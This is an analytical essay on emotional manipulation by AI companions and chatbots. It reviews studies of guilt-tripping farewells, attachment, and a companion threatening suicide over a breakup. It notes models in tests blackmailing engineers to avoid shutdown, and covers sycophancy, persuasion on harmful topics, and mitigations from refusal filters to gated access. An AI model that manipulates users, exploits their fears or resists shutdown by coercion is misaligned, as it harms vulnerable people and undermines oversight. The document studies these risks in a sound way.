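Companies that run companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so they have a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to stop. They first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot, since users can simply close the app. Across three sets of conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, rising to more than half among the most engaged users. An app can therefore often detect that someone is about to leave.

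The researchers then tested six of the most popular companion apps. In 1,200 conversations, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, and they recorded how the app replied. The apps used one of six manipulative tactics in 37% of the conversations. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie that the companion claimed to have taken that day.

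In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase may still be small in absolute terms, because people usually do almost nothing after saying goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and someone who stays to argue with an app isn't attached to it. The tactics may even drive people away, since participants who encountered them were more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. The experiments show that pressure can prolong a session, but not that it makes people dependent.

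Dependence may develop differently in someone who already loves the companion. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into talking longer, claimed to need their care, and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to establish how common this is, but it suggests that a person who believes a companion needs them may stay out of duty, even if they no longer enjoy its company. Experiments with unfamiliar chatbots are likely to miss this.

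A company can also gain leverage without any pleading, because it can change or remove the companion its users know. De Freitas and colleagues recount that Replika users reported grief-like reactions when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a later finding that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. People who would grieve for a companion might pay a lot to keep it, or accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

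### Does capture require accurate inference?

The chatbot in the opening case used an accurate guess about the man's fear of abandonment, but much of the attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial didn't depend on such insight into the individual. The researchers used the same steering vector for everyone. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most of the results, although people noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Even without memory, people rated warm versions 13 points more personalized than cold ones, so warmth can apparently make people feel known by a system that has very little information about them. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested likewise had only four exchanges to draw on when they tried to stop the user from leaving.

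Kirk and colleagues also found that people became sadder about stopping even as they felt less and less understood. The trial can't rule out that understanding matters, because the researchers measured whether people felt understood, not whether the chatbot was right about them. Warmth also raised feeling understood more than it raised the other three attachment ratings, so feeling understood may help an attachment form even if the attachment later outlasts it. The trial used Llama 3.1, a much smaller model than the leading ones, and gave it only a few minutes a day to learn about each person. A more perceptive chatbot with a year of messages might keep people feeling understood for longer.

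Williams and Carroll's result does depend on inference, because a model can't single out 2% of its users without some way to recognize them. A simple calculation shows how accurate it has to be. Suppose a share s of users is susceptible to a manipulative reply. The reply gains g units of approval from a susceptible user and loses c units from anyone else. If the model uses it on a fraction h of susceptible users and a fraction f of the others, its average gain per user is:

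shg − (1 − s)fc

If 2% of users are susceptible and g equals c, manipulation gains more approval than it loses only if f is less than about a fiftieth of h. A model that recognized 74% of susceptible users would have to misjudge fewer than 1.5% of the other users. If it misjudged 26% of them, as a typical automated lie detector might, it would lose far more approval than it gained, and training would discourage manipulation.

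The required accuracy falls quickly if more people are susceptible or the penalty for a mistake is smaller. Most people enjoy moderate warmth, at least at first, so a company can offer it to everyone without inferring anything. A scammer who guesses wrong loses only a message, so c is close to zero. Accurate inference matters most to a system that gains from exploiting a few people but needs to keep the approval of the rest. A popular chatbot trained on user feedback is roughly in this position.

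Limiting what a chatbot can infer or remember would therefore make it harder to single out people like the lonely man, but would probably do less to prevent attachment. A warm chatbot could still become important to him even if it treated him the same as everyone else. The limits would also make it less likely to detect that his messages get longer after midnight, or to remember the friend he could call.

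## Can a model keep the understanding and lose the manipulation?

A model probably can't keep its understanding of people and completely lose the ability to manipulate them. A chatbot that comforts a lonely man and one that exploits him can rely on the same guess about what he fears, and differ only in how they use it. Developers can still make manipulation less likely by making the chatbot worse at guessing such things, changing what it aims to do with its replies, or limiting which replies it may send. Each option has drawbacks, and making the chatbot worse at guessing tends to make it less helpful as well as less harmful.

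### One belief, two aims

Suppose a chatbot chooses its replies in two steps. It reads the conversation, x, and estimates how likely each possible state of mind, θ, is. Call this estimate P(θ|x). It then gives each possible message, m, a score, adding up over all the states of mind:

V(m) = Σ P(θ|x) · U(m, θ)

Here U(m, θ) is the value of sending message m to someone in state θ. The chatbot sends the message with the highest score. Whoever sets U decides whether it measures value to the user or to the company that operates the chatbot, and can switch from one to the other without changing P(θ|x).

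On the night the man asks whether the chatbot will still be there tomorrow, he may be afraid of being abandoned, or he may only want to know whether the app will be down for maintenance. The table gives invented values for three replies.

| Reply | Value to him if afraid | Value to him if only asking | Value to company if afraid | Value to company if only asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest calling his friend | 8 | 2 | −5 | −1 |
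| Say that people drift away but it never will | −6 | −2 | 20 | −10 |
| Confirm that the app will be running | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

After months of messages, the chatbot estimates an 80% probability that he is afraid. It uses the same estimate whether it serves his interests or the company's. If it serves his, suggesting the friend scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, more than either alternative. If it serves the company's, the line about people drifting away scores 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14, the highest score by a wide margin.

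If the chatbot has no memory of him and knows only that one in five people who ask this question are afraid, both versions confirm that the app will be running. That answer scores 5.4 for him and 2 for the company. Removing the memory eliminates the manipulation, but also the suggestion to call his friend.

A moderate loss of accuracy would stop the manipulation and leave the help only if the company loses enough when it misjudges someone. In this example, suggesting the friend is best for the man when the probability that he is afraid exceeds 44%, while manipulating him benefits the company when that probability exceeds 40%. A chatbot that became gradually less sure of his fear would therefore stop helping slightly before it stopped manipulating. If the company lost 40 points instead of 10 from a misjudged attempt, manipulation would benefit it only above 70%, and a less perceptive chatbot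 could still help him safely. If the company lost nothing, the threshold for manipulation would fall to 10%. Scammers lose almost nothing when they misjudge someone, so weaker inference gives the least protection against them.

The formula is an idealization. Language models don't store their beliefs and aims in separate places that a developer can edit, so training meant to change one may change the other. Helping and exploiting someone also don't always require the same knowledge. A mathematics tutor needs to know which step a student has misunderstood, but would lose little by being unable to infer whether she is lonely. The knowledge needed to help and the knowledge needed to exploit are hardest to separate in therapy and companionship, where a good helper often has to address the same fear that a manipulator would exploit.

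### What happens when people get better at reading minds

Developmental psychologists have tested something close to this argument on children. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) worked with three-year-olds who had not yet learned to deceive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game they used. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed, then pointed to a cup to show where it was supposedly hidden. The experimenter always chose that cup, so the child could win the candy only by lying.

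The researchers selected 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds and randomly assigned them to six sessions of one of two kinds of training. One group learned about mental states. A child might be shown a pencil box, find that it held something else, and then work out what another person would expect to find in it, the same kind of problem as Sam's bag of popcorn. The other group learned about physical concepts. The children who learned about mental states began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month.

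These children wanted the sticker from the start, but they didn't yet understand that they could make someone else believe something false. In the formula, U stayed the same while their understanding of other minds improved, and they then began to deceive.

The skill can also be used for kinder purposes, such as telling polite lies. *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had not told a polite lie when they received a disappointing gift. After four weekly lessons about story characters' mental states, children were more likely to tell such a lie than children who had read stories about physical events. The effect had faded six months later. Children were also asked during the lessons what a character could do or say to change someone else's mind, so the lessons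 taught some influence along with understanding.

These experiments make the link between understanding and lying look stronger than it is in everyday life. The three-year-olds played a game in which they could win a prize only by lying, and most situations don't reward deception so reliably. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which children with better theory of mind lied only slightly more. One found that theory of mind was about equally related to lies that protect other people and lies that harm them.

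Among adults, the effect of emotional skill seems to depend on what a person wants. *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (Côté et al., 2011) reports two studies of emotion-regulation knowledge, or knowing how to manage emotions effectively. In the first, people who cared more about being moral behaved more generously in a social dilemma, where self-interest conflicts with the good of the group. In the second, people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate and exploit others, treated their colleagues worse. Both relationships were stronger among people with more emotion-regulation knowledge.

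The formula predicts this pattern, since the same knowledge made good aims more beneficial and bad aims more harmful. But the researchers did not assign anyone a level of knowledge or a personality, so something else that varies with emotional skill, such as intelligence, could explain part of the pattern.

### Are manipulative people good at reading others?

Manipulative people don't seem to be unusually perceptive on average, which suggests that manipulation doesn't require unusual insight. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found that Machiavellianism had a correlation of −0.089 with cognitive empathy and −0.291 with affective empathy. It therefore accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people in cognitive empathy and about 8% in affective empathy. Machiavellian people say they understand others almost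 as well as anyone else does, but they share others' feelings noticeably less.

Most of these studies measured empathy with questionnaires, and Shukla and Upadhyay cite evidence that people's answers reflect how much they want to empathize more than how well they can. Performance tests are better evidence. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks, both those about thoughts and those about feelings. This complicates the older view, which Blair's 2005 review supports, that psychopathy doesn't impair people's understanding of other minds.

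A smaller study, *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (Gillespie and Abu-Akel, 2025), points the other way. In it, 92 adults watched a 15-minute film about four friends at a dinner and answered 45 questions about what the characters thought, felt and intended. People who scored higher on meanness, which covers callousness and a lack of remorse, made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into what the characters did. The participants were mostly young women, and one study of this size can't outweigh 42 others. But it uses a more realistic test than many of them, and it separates meanness from impulsiveness, which could easily lower someone's score for other reasons.

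I would draw a modest conclusion from this literature: a manipulator needs a motive and ordinary insight, and exceptional insight is optional.

### What carries over to models

The experiment with the three-year-olds carries over best to models because its result doesn't depend on anyone becoming a worse person. A developer may train a model to understand people better without intending to make it deceptive. But if the model's existing training already rewards something that deception would help it get, such as a user's approval, better understanding could be all it needs to start deceiving people. Williams and Carroll's simulated users provided that kind of reward, and the models learned to identify the few users who could be manipulated.

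The findings on psychopathy apply poorly to language models. People who care little about others may also pay less attention to them and so learn less about how they think, which would give the rest of us some protection. A language model learns about people from text before anyone decides what to use it for, and it keeps what it has learned whether a hospice or a fraudster writes its instructions. The human correlation between callousness and poor understanding therefore need not hold for models.

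A person's character also changes slowly, while an operator can change a chatbot's aims by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. The human studies compare people who have different aims, but one model can have different aims with different users on the same afternoon.

### Weakening the inference

The most thorough way to prevent a system from exploiting a model of a person is to build the system without one. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) considers designs that avoid modeling humans. This approach suits technical work, because software that designs a bridge or checks a proof can be very useful without modeling its user's fears. A system that can't predict how people will react would also have difficulty manipulating them on purpose.

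Removing a model's understanding of human psychology suits a chatbot poorly. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and representing what the writer wants helps them predict the next line of a quarrel or a love letter. A developer would therefore have to remove an ability that basic training continually reinforces. If the developer succeeded, the chatbot would be a poor tutor and a dangerous counselor, and it would be less able to spot a malicious purpose behind an innocent-looking question.

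A more limited approach is to leave certain material out of the training data. Psychological modeling would probably be harder to remove this way than knowledge of hacking, because instructions for breaking into a computer appear in a fairly recognizable set of documents, while evidence about how people think appears in novels, court records, advice columns and arguments about football. Leaving out manuals on seduction and high-pressure sales might make a model less fluent in particular tactics, but it would still learn from many stories that lonely people fear being left.

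A developer could also try to keep the knowledge but store it separately. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies a method for confining dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a language model, which the developer can switch on or off. If this worked for psychological modeling, a clinic could use a version with the module switched on and a companion app could use one without it. The method seems best suited to knowledge that most other tasks don't need, such as virology, whereas almost any conversation goes better if the model can tell what the other person is asking for. A developer might find it easier to isolate something narrower, such as the ability to infer a person's psychological weaknesses from their writing style.

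The easiest way to weaken inference is to give the model less information about the user, which changes x in the formula. A chatbot that forgets each conversation can still recognize fear in the current message, but it can't compare tonight's message with those of the past six months. OpenAI's o3 was far more persuasive when it could see what people had said they wanted, although that result came from only 18 games. Limits on memory are also easier to check than limits on reasoning, since an auditor can examine what a company stores. But they have the drawback shown in the worked example, unless the developer finds a way to delete what the chatbot has stored about the man's fear while keeping what it has stored about his friend.

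### Changing the aim

If the problem is in U, the obvious remedy is to train the model to have the right goals and leave its understanding intact. Most alignment training attempts this. The company doesn't have to give up its own interests entirely. Suppose the chatbot in the worked example gives some weight to the company's values and the rest to the man's. It suggests the friend if the company's share is below about 34%, confirms that the app will be running if the share is between 34% and 42%, and manipulates him only if the share is above 42%. These figures depend on invented numbers, but a system can give some weight to commercial interests without becoming manipulative. It is difficult to get a model to keep the intended balance in situations its developer did not foresee.

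Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier tests had put models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, but it also depends on knowing what someone is afraid of losing.

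The researchers compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test, but not its behavior in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

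This is encouraging because a model has to understand people well to give good advice about a dilemma, and here practice at using that understanding for someone's benefit carried over to the model's own conduct. But blackmail in a fictional company is flagrant misconduct, and it may be easier to teach a model not to threaten an engineer than not to prolong a pleasant conversation by ten minutes.

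The narrow effect of the most direct training also suggests that a developer can't assume a model has acquired the right aim just because it behaves well on one test of manipulation. For instance, a company might train its chatbot never to make users feel guilty for leaving, and find that it now invents reasons for them to stay.

The effects of training can also spread further than intended. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) describes an attempt to change only a model's manner. The instructions for producing warmer replies were to keep all factual details and change the tone, for example by acknowledging the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. Models trained to be warm still became less reliable and more sycophantic. The steered chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial showed a similar link between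 warmth and sycophancy.

One possible explanation is that the instructions called for replies that validate the user's feelings. People who validate a friend's feelings often let the friend's mistakes pass too, and a model may learn the two together. Whatever the cause, the result is evidence that U is hard to adjust precisely. A developer who wanted a kinder chatbot for the user's sake would have ended up with one that tells people what they want to hear.

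### Does safety training damage theory of mind?

The opposite worry is that training a model to behave better will make it worse at understanding people. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious or have emotions, since such claims can encourage delusions in susceptible users. In people, thinking about one's own mind is part of theory of mind, so suppressing a model's claims about itself might impair its ability to reason about other minds.

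The researchers compared three small open-weight models, one from Meta and two from Google, with and without the effects of their safety training. Without those effects, the models attributed significantly more agency, consciousness, sentience, personhood and soul to themselves. Their scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks did not change significantly. The largest difference was on HiToM, where the models scored about four percentage points lower without those effects, so there was no sign that the training had made them less able to reason about minds.

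Measurements inside the Meta model fit these results. They are angles between the directions that represent different concepts in the model's activations. In the layer that Kim and colleagues illustrate, the directions for safety and for attributing minds to nonhuman things were 97 degrees apart, or nearly independent, before the model learned to follow instructions. Afterward they were 122 degrees apart, so the model had come to represent such attributions as somewhat unsafe. The angle between safety and theory of mind changed much less, from 85 degrees to 77.

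A developer can apparently suppress one troubling behavior, a model's claims to have feelings, while preserving its understanding of other people. That matters for emotional capture because such claims are part of what makes a relationship-seeking chatbot attractive. But a chatbot can manipulate someone without claiming any feelings. A model that denied being conscious could still write the line about people drifting away, because that line is about other people. To find out whether manipulation can also be removed without losing understanding, researchers would have to train models not to manipulate and then measure their theory of mind. They would also need larger models, as the biggest of the three has only nine billion parameters.

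Kim and colleagues also found that, with safety training in place, the models attributed less mind to animals than a sample of 500 Americans did and were much less likely to express belief in God. Developers had no safety reason to make the models doubt that animals have minds. These side effects seem to have arisen because the training made the models less likely to attribute minds to anything nonhuman, which was easier to learn than the narrower rule the developers wanted.

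### Refusing to persuade

The remaining option is to remove some messages from the list the chatbot can choose from, leaving the belief and the aim unchanged. In the worked example, if a filter blocks the line about people drifting away, a chatbot that serves the company can still confirm that the app will be running or suggest the friend. It would confirm that the app will be running, because suggesting the friend would reduce conversation time. The man is spared the worst reply but still doesn't get the best one. If the chatbot could also offer to tell him a story that lasts until two in the morning, it would probably do that, since nothing in the offer looks manipulative.

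The most familiar filter is refusal. Models decline many dangerous requests, but for a time they were much more willing to persuade someone to do a terrible thing than to help with it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested this at the research organization FAR.AI in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They wrote 600 claims in six categories, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and calls for serious violence. They instructed one model to argue for a claim and had a second play a person who strongly disagreed with it. A third model judged whether each message tried to persuade, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges 84% of the time.

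When the claims were clearly harmful, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 59 cases out of 100. When asked to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time. Its developers had evidently trained it to recognize requests for assistance, but that training did not carry over to requests for persuasion.

Some companies have since closed the gap. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4, had done so about 30% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a plainer set of instructions it still complied with 75%, and its rate varied widely with how much reasoning it did. Developers can therefore bring this behavior close to zero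 without making a model noticeably worse at conversation, but they have to keep testing for it because a new version can reverse earlier progress.

The same models refused far less often when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control over AI. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of those requests. That may be partly deliberate, since a student might want to hear the best case for a false claim. In the original study, every model attempted persuasion on every harmless topic.

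Refusals based on topic can miss manipulation, because manipulation depends on the tactics used to persuade someone rather than on what they are persuaded to do. Almost any list of topics would treat "stay and talk a little longer" and "call your friend tonight" as harmless, yet a chatbot can support the second with an honest reason or with a threat that the friend will forget the user. A filter for manipulation has to examine the tactics in each message, and it often needs information about the recipient too, since a remark about friends drifting apart can be small talk to one person and cruel to another.

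### Fewer manipulative tactics, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a model would influence people less if its developer reduced the manipulative tactics in its messages. Their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro included 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and dietary supplements. In each study, some participants talked to a model with a covert goal, such as getting them to favor the riskier of two investment funds, while others read cards that argued for one side.

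In one condition, the instructions told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the same kind of covert goal without asking for manipulation, and told it not to deceive the participant or make up information. The comparison nearly holds U fixed while limiting the messages, though an instruction limits them less strictly than a filter would.

The researchers distinguished propensity, how often the model used manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how often people changed their beliefs or behavior. To measure propensity, they had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and turning people against a group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. If each reply independently carried the 8.8% risk, a person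 who received five replies would have a 37% chance of encountering at least one tactic. The true chance may be lower, because tactics probably cluster in certain conversations.

The table summarizes the effects on participants.

| Subject | Talking to the model, compared with reading cards | What instructions to manipulate added |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their view, or agreed to sign a petition | No significant difference |
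| Investments | More people strengthened or reversed their view, or invested their bonus | More people strengthened their view, with no significant difference on the other measures |
| Supplements | Without instructions to manipulate, fewer people strengthened their preference | More people reversed their preference |

In the policy studies, the share of replies with manipulative tactics more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but people's beliefs and behavior did not differ significantly. Removing most of the tactics might therefore barely change the model's influence. This fits the finding that models persuade people largely by giving them a lot of information.

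"No significant difference" can also mean that a study was too small to detect one. Kowal and colleagues raise this objection to Google's earlier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The report found that the model used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessors, but found no evidence that it was better at changing minds. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of belief change had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, with margins of error too wide to tell whether the increase was real. Akbulut and colleagues had many more participants in total, but split them among three subjects, three countries and three conditions.

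People were less likely to change their minds in the direction the model was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group or made them doubt their surroundings, for example by casting suspicion on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. But if the correlations reflect real effects, a filter that caught only obvious emotional appeals would remove the least effective tactics.

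Removing them would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent process harm even to people who don't give in. It would do much less about the covert goal, which someone would have to identify and change. A chatbot's transcripts may not reveal that goal, because they may contain only accurate, courteous arguments for the riskier fund.

The model influenced investment decisions most and decisions about supplements least, and people in India responded differently from people in the other two countries on most measures. King notes that behavior in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behavior outside them. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and mental health among the settings that researchers have not yet studied this way. Appeals to fear may have failed in the policy conversations because the model lacked information about what would frighten each person, which the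 lonely man's chatbot would have.

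## What would gated access look like?

OpenAI and Anthropic already limit their models' most advanced help with hacking and biology to approved customers, after checking who they are and what the work is for. None of these programs covers persuasion or psychological modeling, so a gate for social abilities would have to borrow much of its design from them. That design only partly fits, because a hacking program checks users in case one of them is an attacker. In the opening case, the user is the lonely man at risk, and checking his identity wouldn't make his companion app any safer for him.

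### Lending out a model's abilities

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach, in which a developer lets people use an AI system without giving them copies of it, so that safe abilities stay available and dangerous ones don't spread. The developer has to limit how people use the system and stop them from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the system runs on the developer's own servers, because users can then send it messages without having a copy.

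Structured access works only for models whose weights developers have not released, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. It is already too late to restrict some persuasive models this way, including the open-weight model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments that is small enough to run on a laptop.

### The existing tiers for hacking and biology

Anthropic offers the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted customers. The two differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. If a Fable user asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the safeguards pass the request to one of Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for the next version, with one verification program for security teams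 and another for life scientists.

Sending requests to a weaker model is gentler than refusing them, but it would be a poor way to handle emotional conversations. A frightened person would get a model that is worse at understanding them just when misreading them could do the most harm.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's overview for its GPT-5.5 models describes a similar tiered system called Trusted Access for Cyber. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's mainline models, and *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) covers a specialized model that has been open to eligible organizations worldwide since September.

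| Program or tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations with paid accounts | Photo ID, or business registration as well for organizations; a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming software flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of the team's record, such as certifications or a redacted test report; stronger security controls | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits |
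| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organizations | Identity, intended use and risk | Defensive work with fewer refusals |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | A narrower group of approved users | Stronger verification and account controls | Authorized offensive testing |
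| OpenAI: Biology Research | Organizations | Identity, affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution | Approved biology work with mainline models |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organizations | Public benefit, oversight and security | A model specialized in biology |

The checks for the lowest cyber tier are fairly light. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, compared with two weeks for Red Team Access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's individual applicants must pass a government ID check. OpenAI also gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026, to protect their accounts with a physical security key, so that a thief with a stolen password can't use their approved access.

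Approved users still face limits. Anthropic normally keeps data from approved accounts so it can look for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. OpenAI's biology customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and name someone to oversee how their staff use the program.

Both companies are stricter when an approved customer wants to build a product for other people. OpenAI doesn't let cyber customers extend their access to outsiders at all. Anthropic requires separate approval and distinguishes three cases:

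- In a managed service, the customer's staff use Claude and send their clients only finished work that they have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, clients use software built on Claude, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- In an unconstrained product, clients can do things such as prompt the model themselves. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reasons that direct, unrestricted access to a model carries the most risk, and that the risk drops sharply when people receive a specific output, such as a patch, instead. A companion app would count as unrestricted access because its purpose is to let users talk freely to the model. If developers applied the same rules to social abilities, no companion app could use the abilities they restricted.

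### Gates on the user

A gate on social abilities could depend on who the user is, what the ability is for, or which features the product has. OpenAI's restriction on political campaigning is one of the few options below that come from rules companies have written specifically for persuasion. Most of the others extend the cyber and biology programs or follow from the experiments on persuasion and attachment.

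Checking identity would mainly hinder people who depend on anonymity or on having many accounts. A scammer whose account the developer closes could not simply open another, and a covert influence campaign would need a real person behind each account. But the check would do little to stop operators who are willing to identify themselves to the developer. The University of Zurich researchers who secretly posted AI replies on Reddit could presumably have passed by showing their university cards, and a registered company that runs a manipulative companion app would pass too.

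An age check could keep children away from companion characters or from apps that remember what they confide. It wouldn't protect the lonely man, who is an adult. The two four-week trials of attachment don't show how much an age check would help children, because Kirk and colleagues studied only adults and Fang and colleagues weren't comparing age groups.

Checking someone's profession works well in computer security because penetration testers have certifications and clients who can vouch for them. Therapists have licenses, so a developer could reserve close modeling of patients for licensed clinicians. This would stop an unqualified person from selling the same system as treatment. Professional checks would be much harder to apply to persuasion in general, because advertisers and fundraisers usually need no license. Success in those jobs is also weak evidence that someone persuades people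 honestly.

### Gates on the purpose

The same request can be fine in one setting and harmful in another, so a developer might approve purposes instead of people.

A gate could let a clinic's chatbot infer that a user fears abandonment but forbid an online shop from using the same inference to sell something. Permission could be narrower in teaching, where a developer could approve a mathematics tutor without approving inferences about the student's emotional life.

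Negotiation training needs a different exception. A chatbot that plays a tough buyer has to bluff and apply pressure for the trainee to learn anything. The trainee has agreed to this and has no real money at stake. Gating access by purpose would stop the company from using the same chatbot on actual customers. It would be less effective against a trainee who pastes in a real opponent's messages and asks what would rattle that person, because the request looks a lot like practice.

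A ban on campaigning would stop a party from openly running the kind of chatbot that Lin and colleagues tested on voters. It wouldn't cover someone who asks an ordinary assistant which candidate to support, and the company running that assistant would still decide how it answers.

Purpose gates work only as well as the developer can detect customers using the model for other purposes. In security, the developer can at least compare a request to attack a particular system with the customer's list of authorized targets. There is no such clear violation to detect when a therapy chatbot gradually starts prolonging sessions.

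### Gates on features

A developer could also leave everyone free to use a chatbot but withhold particular features.

| Feature | What withholding it would stop | What would get through |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Searching months of messages for a person's weak points | Recognizing fear in tonight's message |
| Emotion sensing from voice, face or typing patterns | Detecting feelings that the person hasn't put into words | Inferring feelings from the words themselves |
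| Companion personas | Invented feelings and life stories that suggest a relationship | Attachment to a plainer assistant |
| Fine-tuning for persuasion | Retraining a model to send whatever moves people most | Picking the most persuasive of several ordinary drafts |

Withholding memory would work best against exploitation that depends on knowing the individual. Limiting companion personas is better suited to preventing attachment, but the limit would have to cover moderately warm companions too. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial became more attached to those than to the warmest version.

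Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on a customer's own data. Gating it could matter a great deal, because Han and colleagues found that rewarding a model for persuading could increase its persuasiveness more than telling it what its listener thought. But a customer who can't retrain a model can still have a second model choose among its drafts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, though they found little gain for commercial models. To prevent this, a developer would have to watch for accounts that request many versions of the same reply.

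### The lonely man at each tier

A developer could combine these gates into three tiers. An open tier would offer everyone a chatbot without long-term memory or a companion persona. An adult tier would add both for people who prove their age. A clinical tier would let approved clinics use a clinician-supervised chatbot that models patients as closely as it can.

On the open tier, the man's chatbot receives his question about whether it will be there tomorrow, but not the months of messages before that. So, as in the earlier example, it would neither exploit his fear nor suggest that he call his friend.

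On the adult tier, he shows his ID and the chatbot remembers him again. Whether it helps or exploits him depends on how much weight it gives the company's interests, which the age check doesn't affect. To protect him, the model's developer would have to vet the company that runs the app. The developer could ask what the company rewards the chatbot for, and have auditors read conversations with users who seem vulnerable. Anthropic's rules for products already put this kind of burden on the business instead of its customers, but they cover how a security product works, not what its maker gains from longer conversations. When the developer runs the companion itself, someone outside the company would have to do the vetting.

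The clinical tier could work like Anthropic's managed service. The chatbot might draft a note to the man's therapist, pointing out that his messages get longer after midnight and that he speaks warmly of one friend. The therapist would decide what to do with it. This makes good use of the inference while giving the chatbot no direct way to exploit him. But the man wants to talk at two in the morning, when the therapist is asleep, and he may never have thought he needed a clinic. He would most likely stay on whichever tier his app uses.

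### How a threshold triggers restrictions

A developer also has to decide when a model is capable enough to need a gate. Several companies do this by setting a capability threshold in advance and testing new models against it.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows what crossing a capability threshold can involve. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached its critical level for hacking. OpenAI restricted its own researchers before any customer had the model. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the strictest security for work involving Astra, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. After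 Astra's test results and a separate security incident, OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks. It took these steps without proof that Astra had reached the critical level, because its framework treats serious uncertainty as enough reason to act.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published as version 3.1 in April, applies a process of this kind to manipulation as well as to hacking and weapons. It works roughly as follows:

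1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company tests for dangerous abilities. It gives the model extra tools and computing power where these might bring out more of what the model can do.
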